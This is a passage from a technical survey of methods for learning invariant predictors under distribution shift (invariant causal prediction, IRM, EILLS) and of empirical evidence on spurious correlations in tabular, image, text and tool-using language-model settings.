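With limited data the result can be worse. Given 100 examples from each environment, a test will usually detect that a variance has doubled, so it rejects X₁ alone. It will often accept both X₂ alone and the two inputs together, because the weights and residual variances in those regressions hardly change. X₂ is the only input in both accepted sets, so the method would report X₂, an effect, as a cause and leave out X₁, the real cause.

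When its assumptions hold, the method tends to report too few causes. If the environments are identical, for example, every set of inputs passes, including the empty set. No input belongs to all of these sets, so the method reports none. That is reasonable when the goal is to find inputs that are certainly causes, but it is not much help in building a predictor.

### Invariant risk minimisation

For an image, the useful features are not separate columns in a table, so there are no sets of inputs to test. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns the features instead. It looks for a representation Φ, which turns the inputs into features, and a predictor w on top of it. The objective is to

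minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w must be optimal for Φ in every training environment.

With squared error, the constraint requires cases with the same features to have the same average target in every environment. It doesn't restrict the spread around that average, so the noise variance can change between environments without violating it. A representation that discards everything would also satisfy the constraint if the average target were the same in every environment. The training error in the objective favours keeping X₁ instead.

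This problem is hard to solve directly because judging each candidate Φ requires finding the best w in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues show that an obvious shortcut, penalising the distance between w and each environment's best predictor, fails in the running example. Let the features be X₁ and cX₂, and let w be (1, 0). For any c other than zero, the best weight on the second feature is σ²/(c(σ² + 1)), since it has to undo the multiplication by c. As c approaches zero, which is the right answer, that weight grows without limit and so does the penalty, which drops to zero only at c = 0 itself.

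The practical version, IRMv1, avoids this. It makes Φ the whole predictor, multiplies its output by a number w fixed at 1, and penalises the slope of the risk with respect to w:

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ (slope of R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ].

The slope is zero in an environment when making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the error there. For a linear predictor v₁X₁ + v₂X₂ in the running example, this happens when

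σ²(v₁² + 2v₁v₂ + 2v₂² − v₁ − 2v₂) + v₂² = 0.

If this holds for two different values of σ², both the bracket and v₂² must be zero, so v₂ = 0 and v₁ is either 0 or 1. The solution with v₁ = 1 has the lower training error, so two environments are enough to recover the causal predictor.

That calculation treats the penalty as a strict condition, which corresponds to an infinite λ. With a finite λ, some weight v₂ remains on X₂, and it shrinks slowly as λ grows. At λ = 10,000 the weight is still about 0.12, and reducing it to 0.012 takes a λ of about ten million. This is because, near the causal predictor, a small v₂ lowers the training error roughly in proportion to v₂, but the penalty grows only as v₂⁴.

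Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a larger version of the example, with ten causes, ten effects and three training environments. The eight variants differed in three ways:

- whether a hidden variable affected the causes, the target and the effects;
- whether the method received the variables themselves or linear mixtures of them;
- whether the environments differed in the noise of the target or in the disturbances of its effects. (The paper's labels for these two cases appear to be swapped.)

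IRM estimated the true weights most accurately in every variant, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction rejected most inputs, so it made small errors on the effects and large ones on the causes.

A simulation by Fan and colleagues gave a much less favourable result. They used 12 inputs, 3 of them causes, and two environments that differed in the equations for only two inputs. IRM's solution differed only slightly from that of pooled regression, even with the best possible penalty setting, chosen using the true weights.

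The difference in design may explain much of this. IRMv1 imposes only one equation per environment, so with 12 inputs and two environments, many linear predictors have zero penalty. In the running example, one of the resulting conditions is v₂² = 0. With ten effects, the condition would be that their squared weights sum to zero, which forces all ten weights to zero. Environments that differ in other ways need not produce a single condition that removes every effect.

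### Environment invariant least squares

Fan and colleagues developed their own method, environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), for data whose features are already separate. It minimises

Σ_e E_e[(Y − βᵀX)²] + γ Σ_j 1{β_j ≠ 0} Σ_e (E_e[(Y − βᵀX)X_j])²,

where E_e is the average in environment e and 1{β_j ≠ 0} is 1 if the predictor uses input j and 0 otherwise. The first part is the usual squared error. The second penalises any covariance between the residual and an input that the predictor uses, separately in each environment. If a used input has such a covariance somewhere, refitting the weights in that environment would reduce the error, so the predictor is not optimal there. Inputs that the predictor leaves out do not matter. The residual of the causal predictor is correlated with X₂, for example, but that incurs no penalty because X₂ has no weight.

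In the pooled fit for the running example, the covariance between the residual and X₂ is −5/16 in the first environment and +5/16 in the second. The two cancel in the pooled data, as they must in any least-squares fit. EILLS squares the covariances before adding them, so they do not cancel.

The penalty must still outweigh a large difference in accuracy. The squared error summed over the two environments is 30 for the causal predictor and 1.875 for the pooled fit. The pooled fit's penalty is only about 0.2 before it is multiplied by γ, so the causal predictor has the lower total of error and penalty only once γ exceeds about 158.

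The γ required depends on how strong the spurious relation is compared with how much it varies across environments. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with cows on grass and camels on sand. If 90% of the animals have their usual background in one environment and 60% in the other, a moderate γ is enough. A moderate γ is also enough at 51% and 53%, where the relation varies little but is weak. At 90% and 89% the relation is strong and nearly constant, so γ has to be much larger and the method needs far more data.

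A very large γ can make the method drop real causes, because in a finite sample even a real cause has a small chance covariance with the residual. In one run of the 12-input simulation with 300 examples per environment, the method kept all three causes and removed every endogenous input when γ was between 15 and 3,000, but above about 4,000 it began to select a predictor with a single cause.

Over many runs with γ = 20, the squared distance between the EILLS estimate and the true weights fell to about 0.1 with 200 examples per environment. For pooled regression, it stayed near 4 regardless of the number of examples. Invariant causal prediction failed to select the causes even with 1,000 examples per environment. EILLS can therefore work where the other methods do poorly, but these results come from one linear design, which EILLS's developers chose.

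### Environments that differ in the wrong way

Two environments can differ greatly and still reveal nothing about a particular feature. EILLS requires the least-squares fit to differ between at least two environments for every set of inputs that includes one with a non-zero pooled covariance with the noise.

Suppose the variance of X₁ is 1 in one environment and 9 in the other, while the noise ε and the disturbance η both have a variance of 1 throughout. The regression on X₁ and X₂ then has weights of 1/2 and 1/2 in both environments. IRM and EILLS will keep X₂, because it lowers the error and the weights don't change. But if all variables are normally distributed, a different system, in which X₁ causes X₂ and both cause Y with effects of 1/2, can produce exactly the same data in both environments. No method can therefore tell from these data alone whether X₂ is a cause or an effect of Y.

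Invariant causal prediction is more cautious here. X₁ alone passes its test, as do X₁ and X₂ together, so it returns only X₁. This is correct in both systems but leaves open whether X₂ is also a cause.

EILLS can also fail in the example from Fan and colleagues where X₁ and ε have variance 0.5 and X₂ = s·Y + η. The slope of Y on X₂ alone is s/(s² + 1), which is 0.4 both when s = 1/2 and when s = 2. With one environment at each of these values, the regression on X₁ alone and the regression on X₂ alone are both stable. They also have the same average error, 0.5, so EILLS does not favour the cause, X₁, over X₂.

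The residual variance is 0.5 in both environments for X₁, but 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other for X₂. If the noise has the same distribution in every environment, as invariant causal prediction assumes, this difference rules out X₂ alone as the set of causes. The method still reports no causes, because Y has the same distribution in both environments, so the empty set passes the test along with X₁. In practice the two slopes on X₂ should rarely coincide, since this requires the two different values of s to multiply to exactly 1.

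Fan and colleagues say their condition is close to the weakest possible for a method that uses only linear relations. If it fails for normally distributed data, another set of inputs that includes at least one non-causal feature also gives the same average of Y in every environment. Choosing between the two sets then requires further assumptions.

### How many environments are enough?

The guarantee for linear IRM requires roughly d − r + d/r sufficiently varied environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent features in the representation. With 1,000 inputs and 10 features, that is 1,090 environments. In the running example, the bound requires at least three environments, although two are enough. Arjovsky and colleagues report that two environments were often enough in their experiments, but leave open which problems allow this.

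Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study binary classification where some features have the same relation to the label in every environment. The other, unstable features also depend on the label, but their means and variances change between environments. The learner receives a mixture of the two groups. In the linear case with unlimited data, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than unstable features. With fewer environments, its solution relies on the unstable features.

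Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and two unstable features have averages 2y and y in the first environment and y and 2y in the second, each with variance 1 around its average. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but their sum has average 3y and variance 2 in both. A predictor based on the sum therefore satisfies the IRM constraint.

The predictor is also very accurate in training. If the classes are equally common, the sign of the sum is wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with 15.9% for a stable feature with mean y and variance 1. In a new environment where both relations are reversed, it would be wrong 98.3% of the time. More unstable features allow more such combinations, and each additional environment rules some of them out. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more unstable features than environments.

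The work on EILLS partly addresses this. Fan and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough when the features are observed separately, because the method then chooses among sets of features rather than among all possible combinations of them. In the example, the least-squares weights on the two unstable features are 1/3 and 1/6 in the first environment and 1/6 and 1/3 in the second, so EILLS detects the change. But if only the sum of the two features had been recorded, EILLS would keep it too. The result is therefore more useful for tables of meaningful measurements than for pixels.

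The result is more discouraging for nonlinear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves almost exactly like the right one on the training distribution and is nearly optimal for the penalised objective. In environments whose averages are far enough from those seen in training, it gives the same answers as ERM in almost all cases. If the unstable features' relation to the label is reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. The penalty measures only behaviour on the training data, so a flexible model can follow one rule there and another elsewhere.

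This construction requires new environments that hardly overlap with the old ones. It also proves only that a bad solution exists, not that training a network would find it. But the objective does not rule that solution out, and the reason for wanting an invariant predictor was to handle very different environments.

### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

Adding environments does not always help, because IRMv1 checks less than the full constraint. Arjovsky and colleagues had asked whether some non-invariant predictors might escape both parts of their objective. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found a simple case where this happens in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*.

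A simplified version of Colored MNIST has two inputs, one for the digit and one for the colour, each indicating a label of +1 or −1. The digit indicates the wrong label 10% of the time in every environment. The colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The table gives half the mean squared error. "Linear IRM" enforces the IRMv1 slope condition exactly.

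| Predictor | Colour wrong 20% | Colour wrong 25% | Colour wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Full IRM does not use the colour and has the same error in every environment. Linear IRM relies on the colour more than ERM does and has a larger error in the test environment.

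The slope condition for a predictor f is E[f(X)Y] = E[f(X)²]. Both sides are linear in the colour's error rate, so if they are equal at two rates, they are equal at every rate. The bad predictor satisfies the condition in both training environments, so it also satisfies it in the test environment, and adding training environments with other colour error rates would not rule it out. When digit and colour both indicate +1, it predicts 0.96. The true average label in these cases is 0.95 and 0.93 in the training environments but 0 in the test environment. The full constraint compares these averages and so excludes the predictor, while the slope condition only requires that rescaling all the predictions by the same factor would not improve them.

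The failure depends on how often the digit gives the wrong label. In the original Colored MNIST, where this happens 25% of the time, linear IRM and full IRM choose the same predictor. Solving the slope condition for both cases shows that the extra solutions exist only when the digit's error rate is below about 14.6%.

Kamath and colleagues raise two further problems that also affect full IRM. An invariant predictor can have different losses in different environments, so the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss is not always the best elsewhere. A predictor that is exactly invariant in the population will usually not be exactly invariant in a finite sample, so a strict constraint on sample data may reject it. The penalty in IRMv1 allows some departure from exact invariance, but the user has to choose how much.

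### The cost of searching

EILLS avoids some of these problems by comparing sets of inputs, but the number of sets doubles with each additional input, from 4,096 for 12 inputs to about 10²¹ for 70. Fan and colleagues search all 4,096 in their main simulation. For 70 inputs, they use gradient descent on an approximation of the problem. This has worked in simulations, but there is no proof that it finds the best solution.

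Gu and colleagues prove that no clever algorithm can remove this difficulty in general. They consider two environments with unlimited data and ask only whether any set of inputs has the same non-zero least-squares fit in both. This problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. ("Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs.)

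The proof translates logic puzzles into regression problems. A puzzle consists of k clauses, each with three statements of which at least one must be true. Three statements can be true or false in eight combinations, seven of which satisfy the clause. The regression problem has one input for each satisfying combination in each clause, plus one extra, for a total of 7k + 1. In the first environment, all the inputs are uncorrelated. In the second, the covariances encode which combinations contradict one another. A set of inputs with the same non-zero fit in both environments exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for finding such sets would also solve the puzzles quickly.

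The problem remains hard even when at most one such set exists, so the difficulty does not come from choosing among many. It also remains hard when each input is correlated with only a few others. Even finding an approximate answer with a reasonable guaranteed error is hard in the worst case. In ordinary variable selection, finding the best small set of inputs is also hard, but the lasso quickly finds a predictor with a decent error under mild conditions. The theorem concerns the worst case, however, and real data may be much easier than regression problems built from logic puzzles.

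The penalty that Gu and colleagues propose, described earlier as a way to move between the pooled and causal predictors, is also their way of making the computation manageable. In its simplest form it examines one input at a time. Let b_{e,j} be the slope of Y on input j alone in environment e, and b_j the corresponding slope in the pooled data. The penalty on input j is proportional to

w_j = √(average over e of E_e[X_j²](b_{e,j} − b_j)²).

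In the running example, w₁ is zero because the slope on X₁ is 1 everywhere, and w₂ is about 0.06. If we rescale both inputs to a pooled variance of 1 and use half the mean squared error as the loss, the weight on X₂ falls linearly as γ increases and reaches zero at about γ = 44. Meanwhile, the weight on X₁ returns to 1, and neither change requires a search over sets.

This simple form is guaranteed to find the causal predictor only if EILLS's condition holds and the causes are uncorrelated with one another in every environment. Suppose Y has two causes, each with variance 1 and an effect of 1. If their correlation is 0 in one environment and 0.5 in another, the slope of Y on either cause alone is 1 in the first and 1.5 in the second, so the method would penalise real causes. Examining inputs in larger combinations relaxes the requirement but takes more computing time. Examining all combinations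 leaves only EILLS's condition, but the method then loses its computational advantage.

### When some outcomes are missing

All these comparisons need a recorded target in every environment, and labels are often the most expensive part of a data set. Filling in missing targets with a model trained on the pooled labelled data can hide the differences between environments again. In the running example, the filled-in targets would follow the pooled weights of 1/16 and 15/16 in both environments. If a random half of the targets were missing in each, the difference between the two environments' weights on X₂ would shrink from 0.043 to 0.022.

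Jia and Bradic (2026), in *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data*, adapt EILLS to data where some targets are missing. In each environment, a separate imputation model predicts the missing targets from the inputs. They then use the labelled examples, where both the true target and its prediction are known, to estimate the error that imputation introduces and correct the objective for it. This correction keeps the imputation model's errors from passing straight into the estimated weights.

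The guarantees for selecting inputs and estimating weights weaken as the share of missing targets and the imputation model's average error grow. In simulations and an application to bicycle rentals, the corrected method had lower prediction error even with a biased imputation model, as long as the bias was moderate. Each environment still needs some labelled examples, because a correction estimated in one environment may be wrong in another.

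## How far real data show this failure

Most of the harmful correlations discussed so far came from equations or data sets designed to contain them. These examples show that empirical risk minimisation can fail this way, but not how often it does. The strongest evidence that such failures are uncommon comes from tabular data. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compares predictors that use only causal features with predictors that use every available feature. On all 16 tasks, the predictors that used every feature had the highest accuracy, up to statistical error, both in the training environments and in new ones.

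### Sixteen tabular tasks

The tasks are classification problems, mostly using records about people, such as predicting income, unemployment, diabetes, voting or death in hospital. Each task has natural environments. For income, these are regions of the United States, and Nastl and Hardt trained on the other regions and tested on New England. For diabetes, the environments are racial groups.

They sorted the features with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A wider set, which they call arguably causal, adds features that may affect the target but may also depend on it. For diabetes, education and former smoking are causal, obesity and diet are arguably causal, and heart disease is anticausal because diabetes raises the risk of it.

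They then trained about 42,000 models, including boosted trees, neural networks and methods that compare environments. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common label. In 7 tasks, their accuracy fell significantly more in the new environment than the accuracy of models with all features. It fell less only in the task of predicting hospital deaths, where the causal-feature models predicted the most common label.

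Nastl and Hardt regarded some features as anticausal in five tasks. In all five, adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment. Models using only the anticausal features predicted no better than a constant in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. This fits the earlier algebra, in which a cause helps the model extract the noise from an effect of the target.

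Methods designed to find stable relations did not help. On the eight tasks with enough training environments, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and four related methods never improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, a standard method for inferring causal graphs, listed the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly an effect.

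All the results are somewhat optimistic. Nastl and Hardt tuned each type of model on data from the training environments, but then reported the best combinations of accuracy in the training and new environments across model types. Somebody who has to choose a model before seeing the new environment can't select one this way.

### What the causal features left out

Restricting a model to Nastl and Hardt's causal features removes much more than spurious correlations. For income, the causal features are age, sex, race and place of birth. Education, occupation and working hours are excluded because they are only arguably causal, since people with more money can afford more education or choose different work. In the two intensive-care tasks, the causal set contains 5 of 7,491 features. A model restricted in this way may perform worse simply because it lacks most of the causes.

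The arguably causal set allows a fairer comparison. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) applies the same grouping of features to eight of the tasks. The table gives average percentage accuracy in new environments. Group DRO is a form of worst-case training.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
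| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |

For boosted trees, the arguably causal features added 6.8 percentage points and the remaining features added 0.3. For the neural network, the remaining features added 1.7 points in the training environments but subtracted 0.5 in new environments. Slightly harmful reliance on these features would produce this pattern, but so could chance, since the figures are averages over eight tasks and five random settings of the training procedure.

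Even this comparison doesn't separate causes from effects. Obesity counts as arguably causal for diabetes, but diabetes treatment can also increase weight, so a model restricted to arguably causal features can still use effects of the target.

### Why the extra features helped

One possible explanation is that the shifts were mild. Using a feature to estimate the noise reduces squared error until the slope of the noise on that estimate has fallen by half, so the predictor with all features would still do better after a moderate change. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025), a reply to Nastl and Hardt, examines three data sets where the causal predictors had lost by the most. Many non-causal features in these data sets had almost the same relation to the target in every environment. Some of the largest changes involved features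 that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task.

Machlanski and colleagues conclude that these features either do not belong in the causal set or share unmeasured causes with the target. A third possibility is that their correlations with other causes changed, which can also change the slope on a single true cause. A shift measured for one feature at a time therefore doesn't show that the feature was misclassified as causal.

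The reply also includes a simulation with

y = ax + s·bᵀr + noise,

where x is called causal, r contains the features called non-causal, and the noise has variance 1. In training s is 1, and in the new environment it is either 1 or −1. Suppose that x and r are independent and bᵀr has variance V. A model with all features then has an error of 1 if s stays the same and 1 + 4V if it reverses, while a model with x alone has an error of 1 + V in both cases. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on s. But r appears in the equation for y, so in the terms used here its members are causes whose effects change. The simulation demonstrates the harm from a changing relation without showing that non-causal features are the ones likely to change.

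Reddy and colleagues tried to measure the shifts directly. They estimated how much information the environment E carries about the inputs and the target, and found evidence of every kind of shift in all eight tasks. However, their estimates of the change in P(Y | X) can't be right. They put it at 2.06 for income, but the information about a yes-or-no target can't exceed 1 bit. The rules of information theory also give this quantity in terms of their other three estimates:

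I(Y; E | X) = I(X; E | Y) + I(Y; E) − I(X; E).

For income, the result is 0.168 + 0.075 − 0.147 = 0.096. The result is below 0.1 in five of the eight tasks, including unemployment, at 0.02. It is highest for public health coverage, at 0.42. If the other three estimates are roughly right, the relation between inputs and target changes little in most of these tasks, which supports the explanation that the shifts were mild.

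Reddy and colleagues prefer the explanation that the data omit causes of both the recorded features and the target. If the distribution of such a hidden cause changes between environments, so does the relation between the recorded causes and the target. In their illustration, the target Y rises with X within every environment, but a pooled regression on X slopes downwards. Like the proxies described earlier, a non-causal feature that depends on the hidden cause improves predictions in new environments.

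On this account, the non-causal features carry information about the noise, and using it improves ERM's predictions. The good results with all features are therefore no evidence that the mechanism is absent from these data, since it can help or harm. But the measured shifts don't prove that hidden common causes are responsible. If a state changed its eligibility rules for food stamps, for example, P(Y | X) would change without any hidden variable that also affects the inputs.

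Misclassified features could also distort the comparison. Nastl and Hardt tested this by removing features from the causal set one at a time, adding features to the arguably causal set one at a time, and trying 500 random subsets per task. Almost none of these sets beat the full set of features. A single misclassified feature is therefore an unlikely explanation, though 500 subsets are a small sample of the 33 million possible subsets of 25 features.

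The exception was a task from an online learning program, in which models predict whether a student will answer a question correctly and the environments are schools. Accuracy in new schools improved when the model's inputs left out which skill the question tested. The tested skill is surely a cause of the answer, so including a cause seems to have reduced accuracy here, and Nastl and Hardt do not explain why. They also point out that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be the same everywhere. For example, smaller classes improved results in Tennessee, but much less in California.

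Nastl and Hardt suggest a simple reason why standard training might suffice. They say that if every environment contains the same kinds of cases in different nonzero proportions, the classifier with the fewest errors in one environment also has the fewest in the others. This is true if the proportions depend only on the inputs, or if the inputs determine the label. It can fail if the inputs leave the label uncertain and its prevalence changes between environments. In the earlier diagnostic test, for example, the best guess after a positive result is "ill" at 50% prevalence but "healthy" at 5%, where only 32% of those who test positive are ill.

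They also describe a medical case where a model's reliance on one feature could be dangerous. In data from 78 American hospitals, pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care. A model trained on these data to decide who can safely stay at home could therefore treat asthma as a sign of low risk. Yet asthma is a causal feature here, because it reduced deaths by leading to more aggressive treatment. The prediction fails for patients at home because they don't get that treatment. Restricting the model to causes would not remove asthma unless the model also represented the treatment.

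### Do the benchmarks contain the right shifts?

Research on images reached a similar result earlier. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ERM with eight popular methods for generalising to new environments. Their benchmark suite, DomainBed, tests every method under the same conditions on seven image data sets. Carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the specialised methods on average. *ERM++* (2023) reported that further tuning put ERM ahead of all recent methods on the same suite.

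The comparison also showed how much a method's accuracy depends on how its settings are chosen. ERM's average accuracy was 67.0% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on held-out images from the training environments. It was 63.8% when they left out one training environment at a time and chose the settings that worked best on the environments left out. About four fifths of that difference comes from Colored MNIST, where ERM's accuracy was 52.0% with the first procedure and 34.2% with the second.

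Colored MNIST is also the only one of the seven with a deliberately spurious feature. According to *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark for spurious correlations, the other DomainBed data sets test generalisation to new kinds of images without explicitly tying a feature such as the background to the label. If a model trained on photographs does badly on sketches, we can't tell from that whether it relied on the background. Two other popular data sets, Waterbirds and CelebA, contain spurious correlations but no unseen environments.

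A benchmark can expose harmful reliance on a spurious correlation only if the correlation changes enough. Machlanski and colleagues refer to the reversal of a spurious correlation, a condition that Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo discussed in a 2024 workshop paper. If the correlation weakens only slightly, good results for ERM would show that its shortcuts were useful on that benchmark, but not that it had avoided them.

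*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tests stronger shifts by adding a cue to clinical data. Specialised methods beat ERM significantly only when the added correlation was extreme. In that case, ERM relied completely on the cue and did worse than chance once the correlation was reversed. But the specialised methods also did much worse than a model trained without the cue.

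Models that are more accurate in the training environment are often more accurate elsewhere too, but label noise can reverse this relationship. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) tested models on a version of Colored MNIST and found the usual pattern when there was little label noise. With a lot of noise, models that did better on the training distribution did worse on the new one. The same reversal appeared with satellite images that had noisy labels, but not when training stopped before the models had fitted every example. This suggests that the satellite result comes from memorising wrong labels, which can lead models to rely on a shortcut, as Qiao and Low's analysis predicts. If the shortcut had carried useful information about which labels were wrong, the models that stopped early could have used it too.

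### Choosing an optimisation algorithm

We can test for this failure in algorithm selection, where we know from theory which information is irrelevant. An optimisation algorithm searches for the point where a function has its lowest value. Different algorithms suit different functions, so researchers train models to predict from a sample of a function's values which algorithm will do better. Comparison-based algorithms use only the order of the values, so they behave exactly the same if we stretch the values without changing their order.

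Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, trained models on ordinary functions and tested them on randomly stretched ones. They also reran the algorithms to measure their true performance. The table shows the results for two comparison-based algorithms. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average.

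| Features | R² on original functions | R² on stretched functions |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 features, computed from values | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Only those that stretching can't change | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Features computed from ranks | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The model with all features went from the best to the worst, so the extra information did harm. Tanaka and colleagues define a spurious feature as one that adds information about the target, beyond what the core features provide, in training but not in use. This describes the case where the core features are only partially informative, and the rise from 0.45 to 0.85 on the original functions is consistent with it.

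However, most of the information missing from the core features is not random. Apart from chance in individual runs, the algorithms' performance depends on the order of values across the whole function, which the recorded features only summarise. Computing the features from ranks captured more of this order and raised R² from 0.45 to 0.66. The value-based features therefore partly made up for a badly measured cause. They may also help a model identify the function. Tanaka and colleagues say their result applies to tests where the training and test sets contain variants of the same benchmark functions, and they cite a warning that such tests measure how well a model identifies the function. The function's identity would then be a hidden common cause of its values and the algorithms' performance.

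The test shows clearly that the models use irrelevant information, but random stretching may be rare or mild in practice. Adding stretched functions to the training data improved predictions on the stretched test functions but lowered R² on the originals by up to 0.31 across the algorithms studied.

### Text classifiers

In text, it is harder to say what the relevant features leave unexplained. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, avoided part of this problem by adding cues whose origin they knew. Their three tasks were to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, the topic of a news article, and the genre of a film from its plot. For each task they created a spurious cue in three ways, then completely reversed its relation to the label or to the label's hidden cause in the new environment.

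The first kind of cue was an effect of the label. Grunenwald and colleagues changed 20% of the labels at random, then inserted words that matched the resulting label in 70% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other. The words therefore carried information about the label changes, as the colour does in Colored MNIST. If there are two classes and the text makes the original label clear, then in the pooled data the label was changed in 50% of cases where the inserted words conflict with the text, and in about 6% of cases where they agree.

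For the second kind, a hidden variable affected the label. The inserted cue was an imperfect copy of that variable, so it again carried information about the noise.

Grunenwald and colleagues created the third kind by selection, keeping a larger share of the examples where a property of the text matched the label. Selection makes the property informative about the noise only if the rest of the text leaves some doubt about the label. A news article usually makes its topic obvious, but a book review may not show whether readers found it helpful. The property may therefore carry information about the noise in one task and mainly replace evidence that is harder to use in another, and we can't tell which from the accuracies alone.

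IRM did better than ERM in all nine tests with reversed cues, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, IRM did worse than ERM by 2.2 to 11.7 points. ERM's losses in the reversed tests are large, but a complete reversal is an extreme shift, and the training environments were designed to reveal the cue. Grunenwald and colleagues note that IRM showed little advantage in earlier work that treated natural genres of text as environments. They also trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model. Even where the text determines the label, that classifier may not be able to extract all the evidence, so its limited capacity could explain some of its reliance on the cues.

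Shortcuts that occur naturally are a better guide to ordinary data than shortcuts that researchers add. In *MNLI*, a standard data set, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never" is more common in the contradictions, but that doesn't prove a model uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) edited the text to test whether a classifier relies on such patterns. A language model first proposed surface patterns, and statistical tests kept those associated with a label. Another language model then removed each pattern while trying to preserve the meaning, and a third checked the result. If the edit lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label, Ravuru and Srivastava concluded that the classifier relied on the pattern.

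The classifiers BERT and RoBERTa relied on nine and six of ten patterns, respectively. The edits are good evidence of reliance if they preserve the meaning, but they don't show whether the pattern adds information about the label once the meaning is known. To test that, one could compare sentence pairs with equivalent meanings and check whether annotators chose "contradiction" more often when "never" was present.

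BERT and RoBERTa learned from the same data, but RoBERTa does not use some patterns that BERT relies on. If those patterns carried substantial information about the noise, a model better than BERT should use them too. The difference suggests that the patterns are easier substitutes for understanding the sentences. But the two models could also differ because of their pre-training, or because the tests missed small effects in RoBERTa.

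Ravuru and Srivastava also found surface patterns with the same search in *RewardBench2*, a collection of preference data for reward models, which score language models' answers. They did not run the editing test on this data, so their results show correlations in the data but not that any reward model relies on them.

### Agents that search when they don't need to

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, studied shortcuts in a language model that can search the web or run Python code. They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. This method can favour any habit that correlates with success in training, even though it isn't ERM on labelled examples.

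The training set contained 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a search, and 500 mathematics questions, which benefit from code. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues added a cue that looked like a label from a web index to every factual question. After training, they added the same cue to mathematics questions that needed no search. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model searched on 40.1% of questions with the cue and 0.9% without it, a difference of 39.2 percentage points. On harder mathematics questions, the difference was 19.9 points. A model trained without the cue showed almost no difference.

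This cue only makes the type of question easier to detect, and a reader can already tell a factual question from a mathematics question without it. By design, the cue is either always present or always absent within each type, so it carries no information about the noise and can't help predict which questions of that type need a search.

The training data also contained no mathematics questions with a web-index cue. As with two features that always agree, many rules fit the training data equally well and differ only on the missing combination. Adding mathematics questions with and without the cue would favour rules that ignore the cue, if unnecessary searches lowered the reward.

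On GSM8K, the model searched much more often with the web-index cue, but its accuracy was 83.0% with the cue and 84.4% without it, so someone who checked only the answers could have missed the shortcut. Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut by adding a penalty whenever another language model classified a tool call as unnecessary. With the penalty, the model searched on about 0.2% of GSM8K questions with or without the cue, and its accuracy was higher than before.

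Not every cue produced a shortcut. When Yang and colleagues added programming cues to mathematics questions, the model hardly learned to run Python on factual questions. Its mathematics had barely improved during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. The researchers suggest that a shortcut forms only once the model has learned to use the tool successfully. The cue's meaning also matters, because programming cues added to factual questions increased unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. A predictor that learned only from the training set's statistics would treat cues alike whatever their meaning, so the model's earlier training must have made some associations easier to learn than others.
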